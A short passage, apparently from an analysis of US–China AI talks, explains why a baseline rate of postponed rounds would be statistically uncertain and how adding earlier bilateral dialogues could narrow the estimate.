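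Building a reliable baseline will take years at this pace. If one of the first four rounds were postponed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate of postponement would run from about 1 to 81 per cent. A monitor could narrow that interval by adding earlier US–China dialogues on trade, climate and military matters, but would have to assume that governments postpone those for much the same reasons as AI talks.
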